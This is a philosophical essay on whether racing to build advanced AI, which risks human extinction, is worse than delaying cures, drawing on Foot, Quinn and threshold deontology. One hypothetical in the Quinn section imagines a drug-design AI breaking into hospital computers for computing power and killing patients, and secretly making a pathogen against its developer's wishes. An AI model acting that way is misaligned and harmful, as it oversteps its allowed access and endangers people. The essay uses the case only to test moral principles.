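# Negative duties against imposing catastrophic risk versus positive duties to provide cures

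## The argument and its terms

Fast development of advanced AI could produce cures for diseases that now kill most people, but it could also kill everyone. Whether to develop AI quickly depends on how likely each outcome is, and also on whether it is morally worse to harm people than to fail to help them. If it is worse, the people who would die in an AI catastrophe may have a stronger claim against AI developers than the people who would die waiting for a cure.

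In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes that 170,000 people die each day of disease, ageing and other misfortunes, which comes to about 62 million a year. Bostrom cites no source for the daily figure. Bostrom thinks superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than any human) could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, so each year without it means deaths it could have prevented. The catastrophic risk is that most or all people die or permanently lose control of their future. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, in a post quoted in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger was agreeing with an engineer who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our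 lives".

Racing here means developing more capable general AI at least as fast as competitors do, before anyone knows it is safe. Delay means any slowing of advanced AI development, whether a developer chooses it or a government enforces it.

### The argument

One argument against racing has four premises:

1. Racing imposes a risk of catastrophic harm on everyone.
2. Delay only fails to provide a cure.
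3. A duty not to harm people outweighs a duty to aid them when the two conflict.
4. Nothing else, such as consent or a shared benefit, justifies imposing the risk.

Therefore racing is wrong, even if it would save many lives.

Someone who accepts the argument can agree with Bostrom about the cures and about how many people will die without them, but they deny that a developer may endanger everybody else to prevent those deaths.

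Premise 1 looks like the safest of the four, but it is about imposing risks, and Premise 3 is about harming people. Imposing a risk on another person means making them more likely to suffer a harm, whether or not the harm occurs, so a developer whose AI turns out to be safe may have harmed nobody. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that the duty not to harm covers imposing risks. That reason should not also rule out driving a car, which endangers people who never agreed to it. Another objection to Premise 1 is that other developers would race anyway, so one company's holding back might not make anyone much safer.

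Premise 2 may be true of only some delays, depending on what the delay consists of. A company that decides not to train a more powerful model has taken nothing from any patient. A company that withholds a working cure is in a different position, and so is a government that stops other people from developing one. Some opponents of delay say that it kills, which is hard to believe of the first company but easier to believe of the government.

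Premise 3 has the longest history. Philippa Foot, Warren Quinn and Frances Kamm each tried to explain how killing differs from letting die and why the difference should matter morally. Whether delay counts as merely failing to aid can depend on whose explanation one uses.

Premise 4 raises the question of who bears the risk and who gains from it. Surgeons may cut a patient open if the patient has agreed and stands to benefit. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. If the comparison holds, a developer might accept the first three premises and still have an excuse. Another possible excuse is necessity, if only general AI, and not narrow medical AI (AI built for particular biomedical tasks), could find the cures.

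### Negative and positive duties

A negative duty is a duty to refrain from harming someone. A cook has a negative duty not to serve guests food that she knows will poison them. A positive duty is a duty to help someone or to protect them from harm, like a passer-by's duty to call an ambulance when a man collapses in the street. Philosophers often describe the same relations in terms of the rights of the people who are owed these duties. The guests have a negative right not to be poisoned by the cook, and the collapsed man has a positive right to assistance.

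Doing harm means being the source of a harm, as when someone poisons a stranger. Allowing harm means failing to prevent a harm from another source, as when someone does not treat a stranger whom another person has poisoned. The doctrine of doing and allowing is the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm. Most people live by something like it. They think they may spend their savings on a holiday, even though donating the money to a good charity might save a stranger's life, but they do not think they may kill a stranger to pay for one.

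The doctrine compares equal harms with everything else held fixed, so allowing harm can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* contrasts letting one's children die by not feeding them, which is appalling, with killing in self-defence, which most people accept. Even if premise 2 is true and delay merely allows people to die, a developer who put off a lifesaving technology out of laziness would be seriously at fault. But under the doctrine, a reason good enough to excuse allowing those deaths might not be good enough to excuse causing as many.

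Denying the doctrine also has difficult implications. According to the encyclopedia entry, if allowing harm were as bad as doing it, there should be an outcry over the millions of children whom richer people allow to die of malnutrition, dehydration and measles. Some philosophers agree that there should be. But a critic who calls delay mass killing, while treating those children's deaths as merely regrettable, needs to explain the difference.

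Whether delay counts as killing (premise 2) has to be decided from facts about how the harm comes about, before judging whether delay is wrong. It is tempting to judge first and classify afterwards. The encyclopedia entry reports experiments by Cushman and colleagues (2008) in which people's moral judgement of a piece of behaviour affected whether they classed it as doing or allowing. If "doing harm" already means something like "wrongly bringing harm about", premise 3 is true by definition and gives no guidance on what to do.

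### Acts and omissions, aims and side effects

People often equate doing harm with acting and allowing harm with not acting, and the two distinctions usually coincide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases where they seem not to. In the first, an actor who fails to turn up for a performance spoils it by being absent, rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. In the second, a donor telephones an attorney to cancel a direct debit, and a child who depended on the money starves. The donor acted, but seems only to have let the child die. Philosophers disagree about both cases, and Quinn, for one, bases an account of harm on action and inaction.

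In the case of AI, knowing whether someone acted does not settle whether they did harm or merely allowed it. A minister who signs a moratorium acts, as does the donor who makes the telephone call. It remains an open question whether the minister's order makes the minister the source of the deaths of patients who go without a cure, or only removes something that would have prevented those deaths. Similarly, a developer who skips a safety test has omitted something, but if the developer's model goes on to kill people, it is hard to say that the developer merely allowed those deaths.

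People also confuse the distinction between doing and allowing with the distinction between intending a harm and foreseeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the latter with two bombers. The terror bomber aims to kill civilians to break the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber aims at a military target and foresees that civilians will die as well. According to the doctrine of double effect, a reason that justifies causing a harm as a side effect may not justify causing the same harm as a means.

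Both bombers kill, so the difference between them cannot be the difference between doing and allowing. A person can also intend a death but only allow it, as when someone lets a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune.

The doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes intended from foreseen harm, does little to separate racing from delay. Developers who race foresee possible deaths from a catastrophe, and supporters of delay foresee possible deaths from cancer, but neither side intends those deaths, either as an end or as a means to cures or safer AI. Any asymmetry must therefore come from the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

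### Absolute and moderate deontology

Deontology is a family of moral theories that hold some choices to be wrong even when they would lead to the best results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts it with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of a choice depends only on its consequences. Deontologists typically accept premise 3 in some form, but they disagree about how much must be at stake to override a negative duty.

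An absolute deontologist holds that one may never break certain negative duties, whatever the benefit. The usual objection is that an absolutist must allow a catastrophe that a single violation would have prevented. Cook (2017), a master's thesis, calls this perhaps the most common and forceful criticism of absolutism. Some absolutists accept the implication, while others adopt moderate deontology, which holds that a duty not to harm can be overridden, but only by benefits much larger than the harm. Piers Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes such duties as threshold constraints because they forbid an act only up to a certain point.

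Suppose an act would cause *H* deaths and prevent *B* deaths, and nothing else matters. A consequentialist permits the act when *B* is greater than *H*. A moderate deontologist permits it only when *B* is greater than *k* times *H*, where *k* is well above 1. An absolutist forbids it however large *B* is. Few moderate deontologists would name a figure for *k*, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes killing one person to save five as not normally permissible, and anyone who agrees is committed to a *k* of at least 5 in ordinary cases.

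The standard objection to absolutism is that keeping to a duty can lead to catastrophe. With AI, breaking the duty might lead to one too. Racing might end in extinction, so a moderate deontologist will allow it only for an enormous benefit. But 62 million people die each year, and if cures could prevent most of those deaths, the benefit might be large enough to override the duty. Moderate deontology therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the argument's last line suggests, namely that racing is wrong unless it would save far more lives than it puts at risk.

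### The consequentialist's objection

A consequentialist rejects premise 3. If only outcomes count, a death from disease and a death caused by AI are equally bad, other things being equal. The duty to prevent the first is then as strong as the duty not to cause the second, so *k* is 1 in the notation above. Rawling notes that a consequentialist may even think you are morally required to kill an innocent person, if that is the only way to minimise such killings by others.

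Matthew Barnett argues for accelerating AI. When a critic in an online exchange objected that nobody gave AI companies the right to risk eight billion lives, Barnett replied that a deontologist might well find acceleration troubling, given the idea that causing harm is worse than allowing it. He did not find that distinction very compelling, "especially in this context", and described his own approach as consequentialist, a mixture of personal attachments and broader utilitarian concerns. In February 2025 he had also published a post titled *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*. A defender of the four-premise argument can agree with that title, at least as a description of their own case.

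Rejecting premise 3 does not commit anyone to racing at any price. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, accepts that a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points. A ten-year delay to cut it by one point would not be. (He also doubts that delay would lower the risk by much at all.) With eight billion people alive, and treating a chance of death as a fraction of a death, the two trades look like this:

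| Delay | Deaths while waiting | Reduction in extinction risk | Expected deaths avoided | Ratio of lives lost to lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62 million | 10 points | 800 million | about 0.08 |
| 10 years | 620 million | 1 point | 80 million | about 8 |

Barnett's figure for the ten-year case is "nearly a billion" deaths, about 50% more than 170,000 a day implies. The table also overstates the benefit of racing, because it assumes that AI would prevent all of those deaths from the first day.

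Premise 3 makes no difference in the one-year case, since even a consequentialist would wait. It matters in the ten-year case, where a consequentialist who counts only lives would race and an absolutist would not. A moderate deontologist's choice depends on whether the threshold ratio is above or below 8, which the intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five does not settle. If AI could prevent only half of the deaths, the ratio falls to about 4. The consequentialist still races, but anyone who shares that intuition has the same reason to refuse, provided that imposing a risk on eight billion people is morally like killing some fraction of them.

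Some consequentialists do keep firm rules. Scott Alexander's *What Deontological Bars?* describes "constraint consequentialists", who try to improve the world but will not, for instance, assassinate an elected leader, even a very bad one. They reason that far more people believe they can foresee the good results of an assassination than actually can. One could defend a rule against gambling with everyone's lives in the same way, since developers may well overrate their ability to judge the odds. But that defence rests on human error, so it would apply just as well to a confident regulator whose delay led to millions of deaths, and it is no reason to give special weight to harm that one does oneself.

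In his reply to the critic, Barnett stated his position but gave no argument against the distinction. Still, the reply puts the burden on anyone who relies on premise 3 to explain why the source of a loss should matter so much, since a person dying of cancer and a person killed by AI lose the same thing. Much of the later philosophy has tried to provide that explanation.

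## Foot: avoiding injury and bringing aid

Most people think a doctor may let one patient die to save five others, but may not kill one to save five. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) looked for the principle behind such judgements and concluded that injuring people requires more justification than failing to help them. The paper also introduced the runaway tram example that philosophers now call the trolley problem.

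### The driver, the doctor and the judge

The driver of a runaway tram can only steer it onto one of two narrow tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Foot thinks the driver should obviously steer towards the one man.

Now suppose rioters have taken five hostages and will kill them unless a judge finds the culprit for a crime. Nobody knows who committed it, so the judge can save the hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man. One man would again die in place of five, but most people find this appalling. The corruption of justice is only part of the reason. Foot thinks we would be just as horrified if a private individual killed someone and passed him off as the criminal.

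Two medical cases raise the same puzzle. A doctor is about to give a patient a massive dose of a scarce drug when five more patients arrive, each of whom needs only a fifth of it. Foot thinks the doctor should save the five, but may not kill someone to make a serum from the body, even if the serum would save just as many.

The doctrine of double effect offers an explanation. The judge needs the innocent man to die, whereas the driver does not need anyone to die. If the man on the track survived by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver would not climb down and kill him with a crowbar. If the judge's victim proved hard to hang, the judge would have to kill him some other way. Foot once found this argument conclusive, but by 1967 she thought the explanation lay in the kinds of duty involved.

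The driver has a negative duty to each of the six men on the tracks. He cannot keep all six, so he should do the least injury he can. The doctor with the scarce drug has only positive duties to weigh, and should help as many people as possible. (Elizabeth Anscombe replied that a doctor who gave the whole dose to the first patient would wrong nobody.) The judge has a negative duty to the innocent man and a positive duty to rescue the hostages, and can keep the negative duty by leaving the man alone.

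The judge therefore cannot appeal to the driver's case, which supports the view that injuring five people is worse than injuring one. The judge needs the claim that failing to rescue five people is worse than injuring one, and Foot denies that this follows from the driver's case. She points out that even the strictest positive duties weigh less than negative ones. For example, parents must feed their children, but they may not commit murder to get the food.

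If AI developers endanger some people in order to cure others, their position is closer to that of Foot's judge than to that of her tram driver. The driver has a negative duty to the five because his own tram would kill them, but AI developers did not cause cancer. A developer who wants to race would have a stronger case in the driver's position. Bostrom's description of the choice about superintelligence as one between "different risky trajectories" makes it sound like the driver's choice between two tracks with people on both.

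### The hospital gas

The judge intends a death and also injures someone to bring aid, so his case cannot show which of these makes the killing wrong. Foot needed a case where someone injures one person to help others without intending the injury.

In her example, five hospital patients will die unless the hospital manufactures a certain gas. The gas would save them, but making it inevitably releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move.

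The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four traditional conditions for applying the doctrine of double effect. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must not will the bad effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be large enough to compensate for the bad. Making a medicine is good in itself. Nobody wants the sixth patient to die, and his death does nothing to cure the others. The hospital also saves five lives and loses one, the same balance that justified the doctor's choice in the scarce drug case.

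So the doctrine seems to permit making the gas if it permits giving the drug to the five. Foot thinks the hospital may not make the gas, and the dead patient's relatives would presumably win if they sued. Since the numbers and intentions are the same in both cases, something else must explain the difference. Foot's explanation is that the hospital injures its sixth patient, while the doctor only withholds aid.

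A defender of double effect could reply that the fourth condition covers more than numbers. The encyclopedia entry cites a list of considerations for it, including how far the bad effect depends on the act. The sixth patient's death depends entirely on the hospital making the gas, whereas the patient who goes without the drug dies of an illness. But this reply reintroduces the distinction between doing and allowing under the name of proportionality.

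One can also doubt the verdict itself. Muir (2001) observes in *A Defence of the Doctrine of Double Effect* that some people seem to think the hospital may make the gas, and that others have no strong intuition either way. An argument against racing that relies on the gas case will not persuade either group.

Foot later changed her mind about double effect. Cavanaugh (2016), in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, quotes a 1985 footnote in which she says she had been wrong to treat the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it as morally irrelevant. Muir traces the change to another of Foot's cases, in which someone lets a beggar starve because medical researchers need bodies. That person only allows the beggar to die, but intends the death, and seems about as bad as a killer.

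According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), Foot came to think that morality needs both distinctions. Her change of mind does not excuse the hospital, because one can still wrongly cause a death that one does not intend. Foot gives the example of merchants who knowingly sell poisonous oil for cooking. She considers them murderers, even though they want their customers' money and do not want them to die.

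### Racing as making the gas

Racing resembles the gas case more than the judge's case because a developer does not need anyone to die. It resembles the gas case in several other ways too.

| The hospital | Racing to build AI |
|---|---|
| Five patients will die without the gas | People will die of disease and ageing without new cures |
| The hospital can make the gas | A developer may be able to build general AI that finds the cures |
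| Making the gas releases lethal fumes | Building the AI creates a catastrophic risk |
| Nobody can move the sixth patient | Nobody can move out of the AI's reach |
| The sixth patient's death would not help the five | Deaths in a catastrophe would not help to find cures |
| The fumes threaten nobody unless the hospital makes the gas | The AI threatens nobody unless someone builds it |

The match assumes that no safer process, such as narrow medical AI, would produce the same cures. Even then it is far from perfect.

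The fumes are certain to kill the sixth patient, whereas AI only might kill people. Torres cites Toby Ord's estimate of about a one-in-ten chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate that annihilation is more than 95% likely. Foot deliberately set uncertainty aside when she tested double effect on her examples. If the fumes had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing the sixth patient, some people who condemn the hospital in her version might tell it to go ahead. Her verdict on a certain death therefore does not settle what chance of death would be too high.

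In Foot's hospital case, the fumes also spare the five patients whom the gas will cure, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill the sick along with everyone else. Suppose instead that the gas has a probability *p* of killing all six patients, and otherwise cures the five and leaves the sixth unharmed. Making it leads to 6*p* expected deaths instead of five, which is fewer whenever *p* is below 5/6. Each of the five would die without the gas, so making it lowers their risk of death from 1 to *p*. Only the sixth is worse off, since his risk rises from zero to *p*. With AI, most people are in both positions, because AI endangers them but they may need its cures later. We cannot use Foot's case to decide whether a share in the benefit would justify the risk, because she gave the sixth patient no share.

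The number of deaths also differs, since an AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people. As in Barnett's ten-year case, Foot's distinction matters only when racing might, on average, save more lives than it ends. A 1% risk to eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths. To match the gas case's ratio of five lives saved for each life lost, racing would have to save 400 million people, about six and a half years' worth of deaths at Bostrom's rate. At a 10% risk, it would have to save about 65 years' worth. If imposing a risk is morally like causing a fraction of a death, anyone who thinks the hospital may not make the gas has reason to reject racing in both of these cases.

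The hospital also has a strict duty to care for its own patients, whereas an AI company owes sick strangers something closer to charity. Foot says this difference affects how much a positive duty weighs. If the hospital may not release the fumes to save its own patients, an AI company would seem to have even less justification for racing to help strangers.

### Starting a sequence and letting one run

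Foot's argument depends on what counts as allowing a death. In 1967 she distinguished two ways of allowing something to happen. The first is to refrain from preventing it, as when a person who could stop a leaking tap lets the water keep flowing. The second is to remove an obstacle that is holding it back, as when a person pulls out a plug and lets the water run away. Foot counts the second as allowing even though it involves an action.

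Foot gave a fuller account in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984). She treats a death as the result of a sequence of events and asks who started that sequence or kept it going. Someone who poisons a drink starts a fatal sequence and is the agent of the death, while someone who fails to save a stranger from a disease allows a sequence they didn't start to continue.

Foot illustrates the difference with two rescues. In Rescue I, we are driving to save five people from the incoming tide when we hear of one person in danger somewhere else. We may carry on and leave that person to die. In Rescue II, the one person is stuck on the narrow road ahead, in danger only from us. We may not drive over him to reach the five. Foot also holds that we may not make a substance that would save many people if its fumes would poison one.

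She explains these verdicts in terms of rights. People have rights against interference and may also have rights to goods or services, and it typically takes more to override a right against interference. This lets her answer James Rachels, who compared pushing a child's head under the bathwater with finding the child drowning and walking away. Rachels thought that if these are equally bad, the difference between killing and letting die cannot matter in any case. Foot agrees that they may be equally bad, because the person who walks away has no excuse for not saving the child. In Rescue I, the need to save the five people on the shore is an excuse. A developer who held back to avoid a catastrophe might also have one.

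Muir objects that the rescues also differ in what happens if we do nothing. All six people die in Rescue I, but only five die in Rescue II. Perhaps we may leave the one person in Rescue I because saving five is better than letting all six die.

Foot's work gives some support to the idea that it matters whether the victim would die anyway. In 1967 she discussed a fat man stuck in the mouth of a flooding cave. His companions are trapped behind him and have a stick of dynamite. If his head is inside the cave, so that he will drown too, she thinks they may reasonably blow him up, although doing so plainly starts a new fatal sequence.

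Like the fat man, all of us will die anyway, as Bostrom remarks when he says that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies," but we have more time to lose. The fat man loses only the time it takes the water to rise, whereas a person whom AI killed tomorrow would lose most or all of the 40 years that Bostrom gives as the average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence.

### Which sequence is already under way

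On Foot's account, one reason to classify delay as allowing harm is that disease and ageing are already killing people. A developer who declines to build an AI that might cure cancer did not start anyone's cancer and does not keep it going.

Someone might object that many of the people who will die for lack of a cure are still healthy, so no fatal sequence has begun for them. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of the debate, answers a similar objection with the example of a rescue worker who could free a man from the path of a boulder. Whether she drives past while the boulder is rolling or several hours before it moves, she merely allows his death, because the sequence that kills him is "appropriately independent" of her behaviour. The survey concedes that Foot's account is incomplete until someone explains what "appropriately independent" means, but a cancer that would develop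 whatever AI companies did seems a clear enough case.

The AI threat, by contrast, would come from something that developers made. Foot allows people to divert an existing threat, and in 1984 she uses this to explain why a bystander may switch the tram to the track with one man on it. We may also divert a flood towards an area where fewer people will drown. But she says we could not "start a flood to stop a fire", even if the fire would kill more people than the flood. Developers who race to cure disease with AI likewise seem to be creating a new threat to stop an existing one.

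A company that makes dangerous AI more capable would be doing harm if that AI went on to kill people, even if AI development was already under way when the company joined. A developer might object that joining starts nothing. But *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (Woollard, 2008) describes a man who reaches into a tunnel and pushes a rolling rock down the fork where someone is trapped. He did not start the rock rolling, but he does more than allow the death, because he moves the fatal sequence forward.

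A more promising defence is that a careful company diverts the danger by taking the lead from reckless rivals. That would put it in the position of the bystander at the switch. But the defence works only if the rivals would otherwise cause a catastrophe and the company makes one less likely instead of adding another danger.

### What a government may do

Foot's account supports the four-premise argument when applied to a developer choosing whether to build. Racing risks starting a fatal sequence, while holding back lets an existing one continue. Her account is harder to apply to governments because much of the AI they might restrict belongs to private companies.

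*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which examines AI under international law, divides the right to life much as Foot would. States have a negative duty not to take life arbitrarily, which covers only what their own agents do. They also have a positive duty to prevent deaths, which should extend to what private enterprises do. So a government that builds dangerous AI itself is in the hospital's position, while one that restrains private developers is protecting people from a danger others create.

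If the restraint only allows deaths from disease, the government is choosing whom to aid, like the doctor with the scarce drug, and should save as many people as it can. In Barnett's ten-year case, delay loses about eight lives for every one it saves. If risks count as fractional harms, Foot's principle could require a developer to refuse to race in this case, while a government trying to save the most people would let the developer go ahead.

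That is an odd result. If the police learned that a hospital was about to make Foot's gas, most people who condemn the hospital would want the police to stop it without first counting the patients. Foot says that preventing others from inflicting injury is "a very strict duty indeed", though less strict than the duty not to inflict it oneself. A government might therefore have a reason beyond the number of lives at stake to stop the racing, but only if the racing is wrong.

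It is also unclear whether a moratorium merely allows deaths from disease, because it does not quite fit either of Foot's two ways of allowing harm. One is forbearing to prevent the harm, but the government also stops other people from helping. The other is removing an obstacle that holds the harm back, but a cure that nobody has invented is not yet holding back any disease.

Foot's treatment of obstacles is controversial. Jeff McMahan argues that someone who removes a firefighter's safety net so that an enemy will fall to his death does harm to him. Barry and Øverland, whose view Woollard discusses, treat enabling harm as distinct from both doing and allowing it. If a moratorium counted as injuring patients, the government would be in the judge's position, injuring some people to protect others.

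### How much good could justify an injury

Foot said she was not arguing that it is always wrong to injure, or even kill, one person to help others, "whatever the balance of good and evil". She thought the whole matter "open to dispute" when the choice is between injuring someone and withholding aid from others. Killing one innocent person to rescue another is generally wrong, she said, but what we would do if "a great many people were involved" is another matter. She also thought it might matter whether the victim was uninvolved in the threatened disaster.

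This leaves room for moderate deontology, but Foot gives no figure for the threshold, and her 1984 paper is no more definite. In that paper she accepts that rights against interference can give way, as when people destroy a house to stop a fire from spreading. She adds that one may consistently think nothing could justify torture or the deliberate killing of the innocent. Someone who holds that view could still think that enough cures would justify racing, because racing is not deliberate killing.

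## Quinn: harm through action and harm through inaction

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, agreed with Foot that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but distrusted her way of telling them apart. Foot asks whether someone started a fatal sequence or kept one going. Quinn found it hard to distinguish keeping a sequence going from only letting it continue. He also thought someone can allow a death before any fatal sequence exists.

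*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* describes Quinn's example of a man who usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. The man allowed the death, but it would be odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger when he left. Quinn asks instead whether the harm came through an action or an inaction, and here it was an inaction, because the man did not refuel the furnace. Likewise, a developer who never builds a cure has failed to do something, whether or not the patients are ill yet.

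### The most direct contribution

Most deaths we could have prevented depend on both what we did and what we did not do. In Foot's Rescue I, we leave one person to die because we are driving to save five others from the tide. Driving is an action, so why is this not harm through action?

Quinn looks for the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. A contribution that helps to explain the harm only by explaining another contribution is the less direct of the two. Our driving explains the person's death only because it explains why we did not save them, so our most direct contribution is our failure to save them. In Rescue II, we drive over a man to reach the five, so our most direct contribution is running him over.

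In what Quinn calls *harmful positive agency*, the agent's most direct contribution to the harm is an action, either the agent's own or that of some object. In *harmful negative agency*, that contribution is an inaction, a failure to prevent the harm. On these definitions, the doctrine of doing and allowing is the claim that positive agency is harder to justify than negative agency when the harms are equal.

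Suppose an AI company decides not to train a more powerful model and spends the money on safety research. The research is an action, but it explains later deaths from cancer only by explaining why the company did not build something that might have cured the disease. In Quinn's terms, the company's agency in those deaths is negative, even though it acted.

### Two trains

Quinn includes the words "or that of some object" because of two further cases. In Rescue III, we are on a train, rushing to save five people who are about to die. The driver has just left the locomotive, but the train is on automatic control and will keep going without our doing anything. We see a man stuck on the track ahead. We could brake, but then we would reach the five too late.

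Quinn thinks that if we leave the brakes alone, we harm the man much as if we had driven over him, even though we take no action. We want the train to keep moving so that we can reach the five, and its movement kills him. The train's action therefore counts as our contribution. Quinn adds that it makes no difference whether we are driving the train or standing next to a brake beside the track.

In Rescue IV, there has been an explosion on our train. Stopping the train would take time, so we leave it running and hurry back to five badly wounded passengers. While treating them, we learn that a man is stuck on the track far ahead. We can return to the cabin and save him, or stay and save the five.

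As in Rescue III, we fail to stop a train and it kills someone, but this time Quinn says that we only allow the death, because we don't need the train to keep moving. If the brakes came on by accident, we could treat the passengers just as well, whereas in Rescue III the same accident would ruin our plan.

Quinn asks what we want the train to do, not whether we want the man to die. In Rescue III, we would be delighted if he got free. This focus on what we want the train to do distinguishes Quinn's test from the doctrine of double effect, although both depend on the agent's intentions.

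### Leaving a dangerous AI running

Imagine a company whose AI system designs drugs. Its engineers discover that the system has been getting extra computing power by breaking into hospital computers, and that patients are dying as a result. They could shut it down in a minute. They leave it running because it has nearly finished a promising drug, and they need the stolen computing power to finish on time.

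This is Rescue III with a computer in place of the train. The company does nothing further, but it wants the system to continue the work that is killing people, so on Quinn's account the company is doing harm. If the engineers had left the system running only because they were rescuing colleagues from a fire, they would be in Rescue IV, because they would have been happy for the system to crash.

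Quinn's clause does not depend on whether we are the driver, so it can also apply to people who had no part in building the system. A government that could shut down a dangerous system but leaves it on for the economic growth it produces might be doing harm rather than merely failing to protect its citizens.

The clause is harder to apply when an AI acts against its developer's wishes, as it presumably would in most catastrophes. Suppose the system designs drugs as instructed but also starts making a pathogen for its own purposes, and the company suspects this but leaves it on. The company wants the system to keep running, and people die because it does, but the company does not want it to make a pathogen. The train in Rescue III cannot reach the five without going over the man, whereas a system can design drugs without making a pathogen. Quinn's definition gives opposite verdicts depending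 on whether we describe the system's action as running or as making a pathogen, and it does not specify which description to use.

The broader description fits ordinary cases better, such as a man letting a vicious dog roam his yard to keep out burglars. He would much prefer that it not bite the postman, but if it does, it is hard to believe that he merely allowed the bite. However, the broader description also applies if the company keeps the dangerous system on because a hospital's ventilators depend on it. The company again needs the system to keep running, so it would count as doing harm, even though its reason is much closer to that of the rescuers in Rescue IV.

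A company that built the system has a further problem, because training and releasing it were actions. Those actions contributed to the deaths, and not only by explaining why the company later failed to shut the system down. So on Quinn's account, a developer can do harm even if it loses control of the system immediately after release and desperately wants to stop it.

The developer would have a weak excuse in saying that the AI did the killing, though the excuse has some support. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, notes that we do not usually say someone did harm if the harm came about wholly through another's independent will. Queen Elizabeth I still counts as having killed Mary, Queen of Scots, because the executioner was obeying her order, but an AI that defies its developer looks more independent than an executioner. The trouble is that if this excuse worked, it would be stronger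 the less control a developer had over what it built. A tiger's independence would likewise do little to excuse a zookeeper who opened its cage.

### Whether delay lets disease act for us

Quinn's clause covers forces as well as objects, so a supporter of racing might use it to argue against delay. On this argument, if we can control a disease and choose not to, the disease's action may count as ours.

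It counts only if we want the disease to act. People who favour delay to avoid a catastrophe would be glad if every cancer disappeared tomorrow, and that would serve their purpose just as well. They are like the rescuers in Rescue IV. A government that held back cures to save money on pensions would be different, because it would need people to keep dying.

Quinn's argument about the runaway trolley is a poor model for an argument that delay kills, although it might seem to threaten this answer. He argues that a bystander who refuses to switch the trolley, in order to spare the one man on the side track, must want it to continue along the main track. He concludes that the trolley's killing of the five counts as the bystander's positive agency, so the choice is between harming five and harming one. But the bystander's purpose would be served just as well if the trolley derailed before reaching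 the five, so by the test Quinn uses in Rescue IV, the bystander only allows their deaths.

A government moratorium fits Quinn's account less well, because issuing an order is an action. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* points out that Quinn seems forced to count every active removal of a barrier to harm as doing harm. He mentioned "special amendments" for some of these cases but never explained them. His account most clearly supports a developer that does not build.

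### A say over one's own body

Foot thought that rights against interference are stronger than rights to aid, but she mostly relied on readers agreeing with her. Quinn tried to show why rights against interference have to be stronger.

Quinn begins with the possibility that rights to aid come first, as *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* explains. If they did, we should kill two people when that is the only way to save one. But once we set out to kill the two, they are also in danger of death, so they have rights to aid too, and two such rights outweigh one. Quinn concludes that the ordering is incoherent, though some philosophers dispute this.

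The remaining possibility is that the two kinds of right are equally strong. Whether others may kill me then depends only on whether they stand to gain more than I stand to lose, so my refusal never makes a difference. Quinn, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a person in this position "has no real say at all", and that his body seems "to belong to the human community". My body is mine only if my say over what others do to it sometimes overrides their greater needs.

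The right protects people only from harm against their wishes. A rule against harming people even at their own request would protect their bodies without giving them any authority over their bodies.

### The endangered and the untreated

Sick people also have their own bodies and lives, and someone dying of cancer may feel that they have less say over their body than anyone. Quinn's reasoning therefore may not favour a healthy person whom AI endangers over a sick person whom it might cure.

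The distinction between harm through action and harm through inaction matters if morality protects people's authority over what others do to their bodies. Cancer can destroy a person's body without anybody overruling that person, so a developer who does not build a cure leaves the patient's authority intact. Killing a healthy person to obtain the cure would treat that person's body as a resource for whoever needs it most.

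The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general problem with an example in which Susan wants to marry Paul, but he does not want to marry her. Their wishes cannot both have priority. We normally think Paul's refusal settles the matter, since Susan's wish makes a demand on his life and his requires only that she leave him alone. Someone who wants protection from AI is more like Paul, because they need developers to refrain from racing, whereas a patient who wants developers to race needs everyone else to bear a risk of death.

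A critic can reply that a say over one's body is worth little to a dead person. If we value that say because it lets people live as they choose, disease takes it away as completely as a rogue AI would, and a cure might give people far more control over their lives than a right against harm does. I think this is the basic disagreement between Quinn and the consequentialist. Quinn is concerned with who has the right to decide, so his argument will not persuade someone who cares only about how much control people end up with.

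On Quinn's view, a cancer patient who wants no part in the gamble has the same right against it as a healthy person, so the view does not favour the healthy as such. A patient who would gladly take the risk can give up that right, but only for their own body.

Quinn's argument also doesn't establish how strong the right must be. In the notation used earlier, it requires a threshold *k* greater than 1, because at *k* = 1 a person's refusal never counts. Quinn surely had a threshold higher than 1.01 in mind, since at 1.01 a refusal would hardly ever count. But one could accept everything he says about ownership and still think that a benefit of eight lives for each life lost, as in Barnett's ten-year case, is enough to override the right.

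### Bennett's objection

Quinn relies on us to recognise an action when we see one. But why is pushing a boulder at someone an action, rather than a failure to leave the boulder where it is? Bennett had already tried to draw a similar line precisely in *Morality and Consequences* (1980), and concluded that the line has no moral importance.

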